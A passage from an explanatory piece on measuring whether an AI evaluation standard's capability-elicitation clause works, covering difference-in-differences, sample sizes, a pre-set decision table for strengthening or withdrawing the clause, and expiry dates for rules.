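Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the clause. That is doubtful when evaluators choose whether to adopt it, since the keenest adopters may already have been improving faster. Lane recommends looking for groups whose adoption differs because of some outside factor, such as one government requiring the standard a year before its neighbour does.

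Sample size is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that 3-point effect, the team would have to repeat about 2,900 tests for each group in each of the two years, and few fields of AI evaluation produce that many reports. Lane accepts that a full evaluation may be impossible with too few cases, and warns that the final benefits of a standard may take years to appear. For now, a panel could use published reports to measure adoption and a randomised trial to learn whether elicitation works.

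(Lane also writes that consensus standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably" increase innovation and trust. An evaluator should disregard this, because it is what the evaluation is supposed to find out.)

### What would change the elicitation clause

In the randomised trial described earlier, the researchers would count wrong "lacks the capability" reports per 100 reports on models known to have the capability. They would count false alarms separately, on models known to lack it.

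Before the trial starts, the panel could commit to these changes to the "should" for evaluators with small budgets:

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Wrong reports fall by at least half, chance is an unlikely explanation, and false alarms rise by no more than 1 in 100 | Raise to "shall" |
| The trial rules out a fall of more than a quarter | Lower to "may" |
| Extra false alarms do more harm than the avoided errors would have done, at a ratio the panel has set in advance | Withdraw |
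| Anything else | Keep "should" until the expiry date |

The threshold for keeping the requirement for published weights needs to be lower, because a mistake there is permanent. Even a fall of a fifth might be enough.

Raising the clause would take a much smaller trial than lowering it. With 280 reports in each group, a fall from 10 wrong reports in 100 to 4 would have a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 10 points, which is enough to show that elicitation helps. But if both groups had 10 wrong reports in 100, the interval would run from 5 points better to 5 points worse, so the panel couldn't rule out that elicitation halves the errors. Ruling out a fall in errors of more than a quarter would take about 1,100 reports in each group, roughly four times as many.

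A panel that waits for proof that a rule is useless before removing it will keep many useless rules. If a rule has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to provide evidence that it is useful.
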